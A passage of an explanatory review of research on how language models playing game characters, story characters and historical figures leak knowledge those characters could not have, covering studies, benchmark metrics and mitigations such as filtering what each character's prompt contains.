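A test that scores only refusals ranks Model B above Model A. Averaging the two columns still gives Model B 50%. Tang and colleagues avoid this by using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two scores. For Model A it is

2 / (1/0.90 + 1/0.85) ≈ 0.87

and they set it to zero if either score is zero, as it is for Model B.

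Their own results include a system much like Model B. They built software that plays characters from novels and stores the facts each character could know. Without the stored facts, the software declined 93.1% of questions beyond the character's knowledge, compared with 81.2% with them. But it answered only 10.8% of questions the character could have answered, compared with 68.1%. The combined score, weighted by the number of questions of each kind, was 17.8% without the stored facts and 73.3% with them.

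Han and colleagues have no such safeguard, so a character who knew nothing would get full marks. The right answer is always "no" when they ask whether a character knows a modern device or a person from another time or story, and the right response is always to decline when they ask for details.

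## Game characters who use what they could not hear or see

When a language model speaks as a video game character, it usually receives a description of the scene along with the player's question. The game's software tracks who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and the description may include events that the character missed. Zhang, whose study supplied the example of the two mechanics, tested what models do with such events when the description marks them as inaccessible to the character. In tabletop role-playing games, players call it metagaming when someone has a character act on knowledge the character lacks. For example, a character may bring a mirror to fight Medusa without ever having heard that her gaze turns people to stone.

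It is hard to say how often games give a model information that its character would not have. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on characters in games and simulations. In 33 of them, the model received a partial description of the world, such as a list of nearby objects, and in five it received the full scene. A partial description can still contain a conversation that the character could not follow. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of a small town with 25 inhabitants, the software sends each character information only about people and objects within a set visual range. That limit would exclude a conversation on the other side of town, but it might still let through one in Spanish at the next table, even if the character doesn't speak Spanish.

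### The glove and the broom

Zhang built 480 short scenes from templates and paired each with a second version that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district, who cannot hear Alex say that the glove is in the church. The model receives a short description of Mira and a structured record of the scene, which contains Alex's sentence and a flag marking it as inaudible to her. Her companion then asks what information she got about the item and its location.

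Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-9B had Mira reply that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". In a separate run, it answered "No" when asked whether Mira had heard the sentence. In the twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and the model had Mira report that instead.

A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version of the scene, and it uses the foil if it names the object or place from the twin. Net use is the difference between the two:

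D = I(target) − I(foil)

Each I is 1 if the reply names the fact in question and 0 if it doesn't. Both of Mira's replies have a D of 1. A model that ignored Alex's sentence and always guessed the church would have a D of 1 in the original scene and −1 in the twin, for an average of 0. Net use is D averaged over many pairs and expressed in percentage points, so it removes the effect of guessing. It reaches 100 only if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the other scene's.

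A program scores the replies by searching them for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. Two people checked samples of this scoring without knowing which model had written each reply, and they agreed with the program on 773 of 782 replies. To measure permitted use, Zhang also ran each kind of scene with the information made accessible, for example by changing the flag so that Mira can hear Alex.

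### Speech in another language and speech out of earshot

The largest set of scenes uses three characters from an existing game series, Kerry, Rogue and Panam. Someone speaks Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which are not on the character's list of languages, or speaks English, with a flag stating that the character cannot hear it. Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with at most 40 billion parameters. All could translate the hidden facts at least 85% of the time in every language, so they had the knowledge their characters lacked.

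Net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. No model was below 45 points on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the models got the facts from the hidden speech.

The figures may be higher because the scenes are short and contain only one hidden fact, which leaves a character little else to talk about, and because the question to Mira presupposes that she learned something. But the leak also occurs without a leading question. For speech in an unknown language, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what had been said, 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. Zhang did not test a longer scene with more people, which might make the secret less prominent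 but would also require the model to keep track of what each of them knows.

In a separate run, ten of the 11 models correctly stated, in 87% to 100% of scenes, that the character could not understand the foreign speech. In the scenes with correct statements, net use was still 68.4 points, slightly higher than in all scenes together. Some replies acknowledged that the character could not understand the speech and still used it, as when a character said "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then mentioned the parking lot where the object was. Misreading the scene explains more of the results for unheard speech. Phi-4 gave the right answer about what the character could hear in only 34% of scenes, and Nemotron-3-Nano in 54%.

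Stating the boundary more clearly helped, but usually not enough. A bare list of the character's languages leaves the model to work out that the character doesn't understand Spanish. Adding a flag that says so reduced net use from 66.7 to about 45 points, and adding a full sentence to the list reduced it to about 34. Google's Gemma-4-31B, the model in the opening example, responded particularly well, leaking 45.7 points with the list alone and 3.1 with the flag. But six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points with the full sentence.

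Whether unheard speech or foreign speech seems harder for models to ignore depends on the wording. With a flag in both cases, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than speech in an unknown language. But when the scene description stated that the character couldn't hear the speech, net use for unheard speech fell to about 46 points, well below the 66.7 for foreign speech with only a list of languages. So these results don't show that deafness is harder for models to portray than a language barrier.

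### Hidden actions, private messages and where characters search

Zhang then simplified the scenes to a single event and added scenes in which the character cannot see an action or cannot read a message. The results below come from 96 scenes with invented characters like Mira, whom the models could not have learned about in training. The last column comes from a smaller test in which the character chooses between two places to search. It shows how much the share of characters choosing a place rises when the hidden fact is changed to point there.

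| What the character misses | What the character can still observe | Net use in speech (11 models) | Shift in search choices (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech out of earshot | Nothing | 74.7 points | 63.3 points |
| Speech in an unknown language | Someone says something in that language | 35.6 points | 54.7 points |
| A hidden action | Someone appears to put something away | 60.6 points | 49.2 points |
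| A private message | Someone sends a message | 72.0 points | 55.5 points |

The two columns of results cover different sets of models, so they can't show whether knowledge leaks more into speech or into action. The search test does show that leakage can change what happens in a game. A guard who isn't supposed to have heard the player whisper would tend to walk to the right hiding place, even without mentioning the whisper. If the guard really hadn't heard it, the whisper would have no effect on where the guard searched.

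The average across the four rows is 60.7 points, but models differ in what they leak. Mistral-Small-24B almost never used speech in a language its character didn't know, but most of its replies repeated private messages and speech its character hadn't heard. Gemma-4-12B leaked private messages at 79 points and hidden actions at 24. A model that rarely leaks foreign-language speech may still be a poor choice for a game that depends on secret letters.

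Delaying the question did not help either. In a test with four models, the character and companion exchanged four neutral remarks before the companion asked about the event, which remained in the model's context. Net use was still between 51 and 71 points. For speech in an unknown language, it rose from 42.6 points without the delay to 58.2 with it.

### Larger models and commercial models

In two families of open-weight models, the problem at first gets worse as the models get larger. When the scene gives only the character's languages, net use rises from 13.9 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma-4 family, it rises from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 at 12 billion parameters, then falls to 45.7 at 31 billion.

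Holtzman and West found a similar rise in their stories about secret words. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, but a model that read stories by the 70-billion version matched the secret word to the right story 84% of the time. They suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied stories, which gives a secret more ways to influence the text. A small model may avoid leaking a secret simply because it makes little use of the scene.

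Size can't be the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, leaked 71.2 points for speech in an unknown language and 78.3 for unheard speech. Zhang also tested six proprietary models, which are available only through their developers' services, and most of them leaked very little on the same scenes. The table gives their net use in points and their permitted use.

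| Model | Unknown language, list of languages only | Unknown language, with a flag | Unheard speech, with a flag | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 8.0 | 99% |

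These models use permitted facts too often to be withholding everything. They also understood the speech, since all six translated both hidden facts in at least 92% of tests. Five of the six nearly solve the task in this format, so it is solvable. The exception is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked more with the flag that helped the open-weight models.

A score near zero does not rule out subtler leakage, because Zhang's program only looks for named objects and places. In Holtzman and West's study, Claude Opus 4.6 read its own stories and, with up to 20 guesses, named the exact secret word for 14 of 30. A one-line reply has less room for such hints than a story, and short jokes in that study revealed nothing about the word. The search test could detect leaked knowledge that the character never mentions, but Zhang ran it only on open-weight models.

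The proprietary models were also at a disadvantage because Zhang ran them at the lowest reasoning setting each service allows, which limits the intermediate reasoning they write before answering. The one exception was an extra run of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high effort, where its leak for speech in an unknown language fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points. Its characters still used what they were entitled to know in every reply.

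Which of these two figures matters more depends on the game. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, high effort is the default for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but developers should start with medium or low for chat and other uses that need quick answers. Games need quick answers because players commonly expect a response in less than one second, whereas Mian and colleagues found reported response times of 2.6 to 15 seconds for characters that run on large cloud models. Developers therefore have good reason to choose a setting close to the one at which the leak occurred.

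Zhang turned on reasoning for seven open-weight models, and it did little for most of them. Net use for speech in an unknown language did not change measurably. Net use for unheard speech fell by 8.5 points on average, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on speech in an unknown language, rising from 63 to 89 points. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", and its character then said where the wallet was. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, by Feng, Dou and Kong, compared 24 models on six role-play benchmarks and reached the conclusion in its title.

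### The same boundary in a different format

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B seemed to fail the test with Kerry, Rogue and Panam, leaking unheard speech at 51 and 60 points. In a first set of the simpler one-event scenes, they leaked only 4 and 9 points for the same kind of boundary. To find out why, Zhang started from the simpler prompts and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the longer ones. The features were the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the companion's question. The table shows net use of unheard speech, in points.

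| Model | Simple prompt | New scene layout | New character description | New question | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 87 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested | 21 |

Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points. In a repetition with 96 new scenes, the same change raised it from 0 to 96. The character still could not hear the speech, and the record still included this fact. The decisive feature was the character description for Qwen3.8-27B and the question for Falcon-H1-34B. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point with all four features changed.

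For Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither the layout nor the description had any effect alone, but the full combination produced a leak of 21 points. Testing a prompt piece by piece could therefore miss such a leak. The same model leaked less, 9 points, in the Kerry, Rogue and Panam scenes from which the features came.

Other research has found that format also matters in more ordinary tasks. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that the format of a prompt changes how strongly earlier text steers a model's decisions, and that for one Gemma model the average effect reversed direction between some formats. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports that format affected the scores of four models to very different degrees, but traces much of the effect to answers that a program could not parse. Parsing failures don't explain the effect here, because when the character could hear the same speech, the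 program detected the open-weight models using it in 80% to 100% of replies on average in every format. The new formats specifically changed what the models did with speech the character couldn't hear.

A developer's prompt will differ from all of these, so a model that keeps a secret in a published test may still leak one in the game. A small change to the character description could also cause leaks in a game that had none. The results for the four proprietary models that stayed near zero are more reassuring, but those models were tested on only two versions of the prompt, both with short scenes and a single secret.

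### Instructions and filters

Zhang suspected that models write a character's lines as a story's author would, from the position of someone who sees the whole scene. If so, a model should leak about as much when it writes openly as the scene's author as when it plays the character. On these prompts, the leak was 82 points for speech in an unknown language and 87 for unheard speech when models played the character, and 76 and 81 when they wrote as the author. These similar rates fit the suspicion but do not prove it, since different processes could produce them and Zhang did not examine the models' internals. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand reduced the leak by about 20 points, but also reduced permitted use by 9 points.

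A more elaborate instruction has the model first list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. This reduced net use by 64.7% on average and permitted use by only 2.0 points, although the drop in permitted use was 5.1 points for speech in Chinese. The method depends on the model keeping hidden facts out of the list. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did so and then leaked almost nothing in their answers. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for speech in an unknown language.

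The remaining methods change the scene before the model writes the reply. In self-filtering, the model reduces the scene to what the character can perceive. In event removal, the game's software deletes any event the character cannot fully access. In the character view, the software instead replaces such an event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Zhang compared these methods on six models, and the table averages the results over speech out of earshot, speech in an unknown language, hidden actions and private messages.

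| Method | Net use | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Full scene with a flag | 48 points | 89% |
| Full scene with a flag and a written rule | 31 points | 96% |
| Self-filtering | 19 points | 73% |
| Event removal | 0 points | 87% |
| Character view | 0 points | 87% |

Self-filtering reduces leaks more than a written rule does, but it often also removes information the character should have. When Casey speaks Japanese to a character who understands it, Qwen3.8-27B's filtered scene includes only that Casey says something in Japanese. The model's permitted use for foreign speech fell from 86% to 0%. Self-filtering also failed to stop most leaks of unheard speech, for which net use was still 47.7 points.

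Event removal and the character view look the same in the table because both stop the leak and preserve permitted use, but they differ in what the character notices. In a test with four models, characters mentioned the observable part of an event in only 32% of replies after event removal, compared with 100% under the character view.

Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view reduced net use from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. In the search test, the hidden fact no longer affected where characters looked. With the character view, Qwen3.5-9B had Mira say that her teammates hadn't shared their findings yet. When the flag allowed her to hear Alex, she correctly reported the glove in the church.

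A model predictably can't repeat a sentence it never received. More usefully, removing the sentence has few drawbacks and works even for models that ignore every instruction. However, the game needs an accurate record of what each character can perceive, and someone has to decide what remains observable when a character misses part of an event. Zhang's scenes included both the record and these decisions. The record would be difficult to maintain in a long conversation where characters pass on rumours or guess at each other's secrets.

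Some games already have such records because their rules depend on them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, had models play Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among nine players. Before each decision, the software gives a player's model only the public events, that player's private observations, a list of surviving players and the legal moves. Only the game engine stores everyone's roles, so a villager can't leak them. A werewolf knows who the other werewolves are, so its context has to include their names, and it still has to avoid revealing who they are.

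## Stories and dialogues in which one model writes every part

In Werewolf, the software can send each player's model different information. But when a single model writes a whole short story or both sides of a conversation, its context holds every character's secrets. The model has to write each line as though it had read only part of that context. Zhang compared role-play with writing as the scene's author, and the results suggest that taking the author's position does little to prevent leaks.

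### Two strangers with a friend in common

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of generating conversations with GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B. They used 90 social situations in which each of two characters has a private goal. In "script" mode, the model receives all the information and writes the whole conversation at once. In "agents" mode, two copies of the model take turns, and each receives only its own character's information.

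In one situation, Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party and want to find out whether they have a friend in common. Donovan's private goal lists his friends as Chris, Chester, Wendell, Demetrius and Jacob. Benjamin's lists Joseph, Lillian, Vivian, Murray and Jacob. In the script, the two men explain why they came to the party, then Donovan asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, and Benjamin says Jacob is a good friend of his. Only Benjamin's list, which Donovan has never seen, gives a reason to ask about Jacob rather than Chris. In the agents' version, Benjamin reads out all five of his names, against his instructions, and Donovan recognises one.

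A single script like this could be luck, since Donovan would pick Jacob first one time in five if he chose at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how far into each conversation the shared friend's name first appeared, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 in scripts and 0.39 between agents. The agents were also wordier, which might have delayed the name. But in a third mode, "mindreaders", two copies took turns as before and each could see the other's private information. These copies were about as wordy as the agents, but the name still tended to come up early, as in the scripts. So the leak can happen even with two writers, as long as the one writing Donovan's lines can see Benjamin's list.

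### Knowing the other side and controlling it

A single writer also decides what both characters do, which is a second advantage. Comparing the three modes helps separate this advantage from the effect of knowledge. GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters achieved their goals.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: two copies, each with its own character's information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
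| Mindreaders: two copies, each with both characters' information | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script: one writer for both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Sharing the information closes most of the gap between agents and scripts for Mixtral, but only a third of it for GPT-3.5. Control over both characters may also contribute to the gap. In bargaining over second-hand goods, a buyer who knows the seller's target price still needs the seller to accept an offer, whereas a scriptwriter can simply have the seller agree. Mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts on this task. Scripted characters reached a deal in 94% of these conversations, compared with 30% for agents, who tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

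Human judges also found the scripts more natural, even though they could see both characters' goals and could have noticed that Donovan's question seemed to rely on information he didn't have. So a conversation can sound natural even when it depends on something one of the speakers doesn't know.

This matters when developers use scripted conversations as training data. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripts and then had it play single characters again. Its turns became shorter, and judges no longer showed a significant preference for the scripts. It also became as agreeable as the scripted characters, closing a deal in 93% of the bargaining conversations. At the party, its Donovan immediately began naming friends, as the scripted Donovan had, but he didn't have Benjamin's list. He asked about Chris and then Demetrius without finding the shared friend. The model had learned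 a strategy that works only for someone who already knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues report that the training barely improved success at finding the shared friend, but a table in their appendix lists scores of 9.78 for the trained agents and 7.60 for the scripts on this task, so that result is uncertain.

Readers of a study can't always tell which mode it used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, to learn that its original version wrote conversations in a way similar to their script mode, because the paper didn't mention it.

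### Dramatic irony

Dramatic irony occurs when the audience knows something important that a character does not. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 500 very short stories of this kind. In one, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model has to choose whether Mark next looks for Rufus or calls 911 for the injured person.

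Two people who answered 50 of these questions were right 92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.4 61%, while many other models scored little above the 50% expected from guessing. Neither longer reasoning nor letting the models write their own answer instead of choosing one helped much. These models are older than the ones that nearly solved Zhang's game scenes, so current models may well do better.

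Telling the models to pay attention to what the character knows raised accuracy by an average of 14.8 percentage points, and the best model reached 85%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand how people's actions depend on what they know. The improvement could also mean that the models can often work out what Mark knows but don't do so unless asked. In a story that mentions a dying person in the bushes, someone will usually find them, so a model predicting the plot has some reason to expect the emergency call.

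Dramatic irony is a hard test for a model writing a story because the most effective remedy in Zhang's study, removing the hidden event from the model's context, would spoil the story. The reader needs the sentence about the injured person, so it is still in the context when the model writes what Mark does. A separate copy without that sentence in its context could write Mark's lines, but it would produce dramatic irony only by chance. Suppose Mark calls out, "Come on, boy, there's nothing in there!" He could easily say this in ignorance, but the line works because the reader knows about the injured person, and a writer who also knows can choose it for that reason.

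The line is a leak by the definition used so far, because the writer would have chosen a different line if the hidden fact had been different. Fiction therefore needs a looser standard than simulation. In a story, Mark's lines only have to be things he might plausibly have said, even if the writer picked them for their irony. In a simulation, the lines also have to occur about as often as they would if nobody knew the secret. Donovan's question about Jacob would be acceptable in a novel but misleading in a study of how strangers discover mutual friends. In either case, it would be wrong for Mark to call 911 for someone he has never seen.

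### Secrets kept from the reader

In a detective story, the reader usually knows only as much as the detective. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) describes the classic pattern, in which the author introduces the suspects, leads the reader to suspect an innocent one, and then reveals the culprit. The writer has to know the answer throughout but hide it until the end.

Holtzman and West's experiments with secret words suggest that this is difficult for a model, since most models wrote either towards the secret or conspicuously away from it. One of their remedies, which resembles a red herring, was to give the model a second word and tell it to focus on that instead. With Llama 4 Maverick, a reader's success at matching the real secret to the right story fell from 79% to 51%, close to chance, while success at matching the second word was 71%. The method worked only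 partly for some other models and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model writing a mystery might likewise give away less about the murderer if it concentrates on building the case against another suspect, though the experiments didn't test this.

Werewolf poses a similar problem for the model that plays a werewolf. In both *WOLF* (2025) and *Game Arena* (2026), the model writes private reasoning and a public message, and the other players see only the message. For example, a werewolf may note privately that Emma is defending him and is probably a villager, then publicly call Raj's hesitation suspicious. Hiding the reasoning can't prevent the werewolf's role from influencing the public message, because the same model writes both.

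### How often characters know too much in long fiction

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) defines a continuity error as an event or detail that contradicts what a story has already established. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the results for 19 kinds of continuity error. One kind, "knowledge contradictions", includes characters who know something they had no way of learning, as well as medieval characters who use modern words.

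For each model, Li and colleagues report a rate that combines errors in what characters know with three other kinds, such as characters forgetting people they have met. This rate is therefore only an upper limit on the knowledge errors that o4-mini found. It ranged from 0.005 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 (one in two million words) to 0.133 for MiniMax-M1 (one in 75,000). Contradictions in factual details and in the timeline were much more common.

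These rates are almost certainly too low. When Li and colleagues planted 200 errors of these four kinds in other stories, o4-mini found 121. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) counted the same 19 kinds of error in the same way, and found 5.4 per 10,000 words in stories that the newer GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go. Li and colleagues found 0.113 for GPT-5 over all 19 kinds. The newer model is unlikely to make almost 50 times as many mistakes, so much of the difference probably comes from how the stories were checked. Comparisons between models within one study are more informative than either study's absolute rates.

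Li and colleagues found that the number of errors in a story grows roughly in proportion to its length, at least up to about 10,000 words. Beyond that, a simple count becomes misleading, because a model that reads a whole novel overlooks many of its contradictions. With an early version of Wan and Chen's system, the measured error rate fell by about 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again at 100,000, although the writing had not improved. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking that passage against everything before it.

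Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise when an apparent error is deliberate. In a detective story, for example, a suspect may give himself away by showing impossible knowledge, such as mentioning the knife before anyone has told him how the victim died.

Interactive stories are harder to keep consistent because the user can interfere with the plot. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate 100 stories based on films while another model played the user's character and tried to cause contradictions, for instance by accusing someone before there was enough evidence. This second model received only what its character could know, so only the narrator had the hidden facts. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of runs, equivalent to a failure rate of about 4% per turn. Most failures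 were conflicts with established facts of any kind, such as a character walking through a locked door, so these figures don't measure how often characters knew too much.

### Notes, editors and fresh readers

Human authors also know all their characters' secrets, and they have developed habits for dealing with this. Many tell each scene from one character's point of view, which limits the narration to what that character could notice. Writers of long series keep a reference document about their characters and past events, often called a bible, and copy editors compile similar notes as they read. A first reader who doesn't know the plot has only the text to go on and may notice when a character knows more than it has revealed. Ronald Knox's ten commandments for detective fiction, written in 1929, include a rule that the detective must never have an unexplained intuition that turns out to be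 right.

Even attentive readers miss many of these slips. In a second test, Yang and colleagues gave people and models stories of about 600 words. In half of the stories, a character acted on something they could not have known.

| Reader | Faulty stories recognised as faulty | Sound stories recognised as sound |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 93% |
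| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 28% |

As an editor, GPT-5.4 would miss most of the errors, while Gemini 3 Pro would flag almost everything. Two professional web novelists did even worse on Li and colleagues' planted errors, finding on average about a quarter of those involving characters. However, they were paid a dollar per story and read 200 stories in two days, so they worked faster than a careful editor would.

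When Yang and colleagues highlighted both the impossible action and the passage containing the secret, people's score for marking the faulty sentences in faulty stories rose from 0.61 to 0.86 out of 1. With the same help, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.12 to 0.30, but it reached 0.61 when the instructions also told the model to consider what the character could know. An editor's notes help in a similar way, because the editor can check a line against a short list instead of the whole book.

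Wan and Chen built such notes into their writing system. After each chapter, the model updates a record of every character's location, goals, relationships, possessions and knowledge, which it consults before writing the next. They compared this record with a plain summary that the model rewrites after each chapter. In stories of about 10,000 words, the record reduced contradictions of all kinds from 9.2 to 6.4 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but made no real difference for GPT-5.6 Luna (6.7 with the summary, 6.8 with the record). The record can show that a character hasn't heard about the murder, but the model still has access to the killer's identity when it writes that character's next line.

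## Historical figures and characters from novels

When a model writes its own murder mystery, the killer's identity is in the context, and another program could in principle remove it. Hiding the rest of the story from a historical figure or a character in a published novel is harder, because the model learned it in training. A model playing Harry Potter as a first-year pupil has learned whom he marries, even if the prompt never mentions his wedding.

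### A character at one point in the story

*TimeChara* defined the task of playing a character at a fixed moment in a story. Most earlier role-play systems let a character know everything up to the end of the series. The test contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from the *Harry Potter*, *Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *Hunger Games* novels. Some are about the future, such as "Who is your wife?" for first-year Harry. Others are about a past event that the character may have missed. Ron saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas and Hermione didn't, so a question about that event has a different right answer for each. The remaining questions test general knowledge of the story so far, and some contain a false premise, such as asking Harry how he ended up in Slytherin.

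The prompt included the character's exact place in the story and an instruction not to mention anything that happens later. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers using notes on what the character had experienced. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers were consistent with those notes in a sample of 600 questions.

| Question about | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o with two prior checks |
|---|---|---|
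| Later events | 46% | 94.5% |
| A past event the character missed | 74% | 84% |
| A past event the character attended | 90% | 83% |
| The story so far in general | 65.5% | 68.5% |

GPT-3.5 scored 91% on events the character had attended but 33% on events the character had missed, so it seems to have assumed that characters were present at nearly every event. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and self-correction each raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on events later than the character's point in the story by at most two points. Giving the model relevant passages from the novels lowered that score from 46.5% to 33.5%, presumably because some passages came from later chapters.

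*TimeChara* proposes the two prior checks as a method called Narrative-Experts. The same model first works out which book and chapter the question refers to, and then whether the character was there. If the event lies in the future or the character was absent, the method adds a hint saying so to the character's prompt, along with an instruction not to answer or not to imply that the character was present. GPT-4o could therefore date most of the events correctly and then withhold them, but under the ordinary prompt it apparently didn't check the date before answering. With the checks, scores fell seven points on events the character had attended, because the checks sometimes misplaced a scene.

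Not all of the failures under the ordinary prompt come from stored knowledge. Half of the sampled questions about the future used templates such as "Tell me your feelings when...", followed by a summary of the event. If a model playing first-year Harry describes how he felt in the flying car, which he first takes to school a year later, it may just be accepting the question's premise. The question "Who is your wife?" doesn't contain the answer, so a model that replies "Ginny" must have gotten the name from its weights.

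The judge also rated how well each answer fitted the character's personality, and GPT-4o's average fell from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7 with the two checks. *TimeChara* attributes this partly to the judge, which seemed to rate characters who disclose everything higher than characters who say they don't know. A developer who tuned a model on such ratings could end up training it to reveal things the character shouldn't know.

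Later tests differ in whether they also check that a character uses the knowledge it should have. In one part of *Living the Novel* (2025), 100 questions concern future events and any expression of ignorance counts as correct, so a character who knew nothing would pass. Tang and colleagues, whose software limits each character's memory to its own perspective, avoid this problem by mixing such questions with ones the character can answer. Their test has 4,386 questions from eight novels. *ArcANE* (2026) argues that tests tied to a moment in a story have covered only factual recall and choices between fixed options, and not how a character who has lived through only part of the plot would behave.

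### Forty characters and a multiple-choice exam

In *CHARM*, a test by Han and colleagues, the gap between a character's time and the things the character is asked about is usually centuries rather than a few chapters. The test has 40 characters from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Each region contributes four historical and four contemporary characters, half of them real and half invented. The models play the 20 historical characters, including Confucius, Don Quixote and the pirate Sandokan, and answer questions about 30 modern things or about the contemporary characters from the same region. Two native reviewers per region checked the questions.

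For example, in the first run, a model playing Shakespeare has to answer yes or no to "Do you know Beth Harmon?" In the second, it has to choose the answer Shakespeare would most likely give when asked who taught her to play chess. The options include the true answer, which is Mr Shaibel, the orphanage's custodian, and a false version in which he is its librarian. Two more options are the head of a nearby chess club and a well-known chess writer. The correct choice for Shakespeare is "I cannot answer that question".

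In the third run, the model plays Beth Harmon and chooses from the same list. The list includes the librarian because a model with only a vague memory of the series might pick him by mistake. If the model answers "no" in the first run and picks the custodian in the other two, it has recognised the limit of Beth's knowledge and shown that it has the fact, but it hasn't stayed within that limit when playing her.

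The table shows how often models recognised the boundary in the yes/no questions and how often they correctly declined to answer in the exam. The last two columns show how often a model recognised the boundary but answered anyway.

| Model | Recognised the boundary | Correctly declined | Recognised but answered: people and characters | Recognised but answered: modern things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
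| GPT-4o (2024) | 91.3% | 18.9% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 87.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 55.6% | 6.8% |

The overall figure for GPT-5.5 averages two very different results. When playing Shakespeare, the model almost never discusses smartphone batteries but nearly always answers questions about Beth Harmon. On questions about people, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-4o. Both newer models in the table already have successors, and Zhang's results for game scenes suggest that these may do better.

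Han and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the fact and fail to suppress it. Their results support this well for the two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but hardly at all for GPT-4o. They count a case as confirmed if the model recognised the boundary, chose the true answer anyway, and chose it again when playing the person. Confirmed cases made up 510 of the roughly 640 in which GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary and answered, 388 of about 410 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and only 47 of about 570 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues report a rate of 78.3% for GPT-4o because they count only the cases in which it first chose the true answer, and it mostly chose false ones.

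Averaged over six models, the rate of recognising a boundary but answering anyway was 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for English-speaking ones, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble suppressing facts about well-documented characters, of whom they have stronger knowledge. This would explain the low rates for Indonesia and Korea, but the English-speaking characters should then have the highest rate. For GPT-5.5 they have the lowest, at 38.9%, compared with 50.4% for Korean characters. Each region also has its own questions and only four characters, so a few unusual items can shift its average. For example, the test classes the film boxer Rocky Balboa as historical and marks him wrong if he knows what a smartphone is, although his films follow him into the twenty-first century.

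### Whether the models fail to suppress what they know

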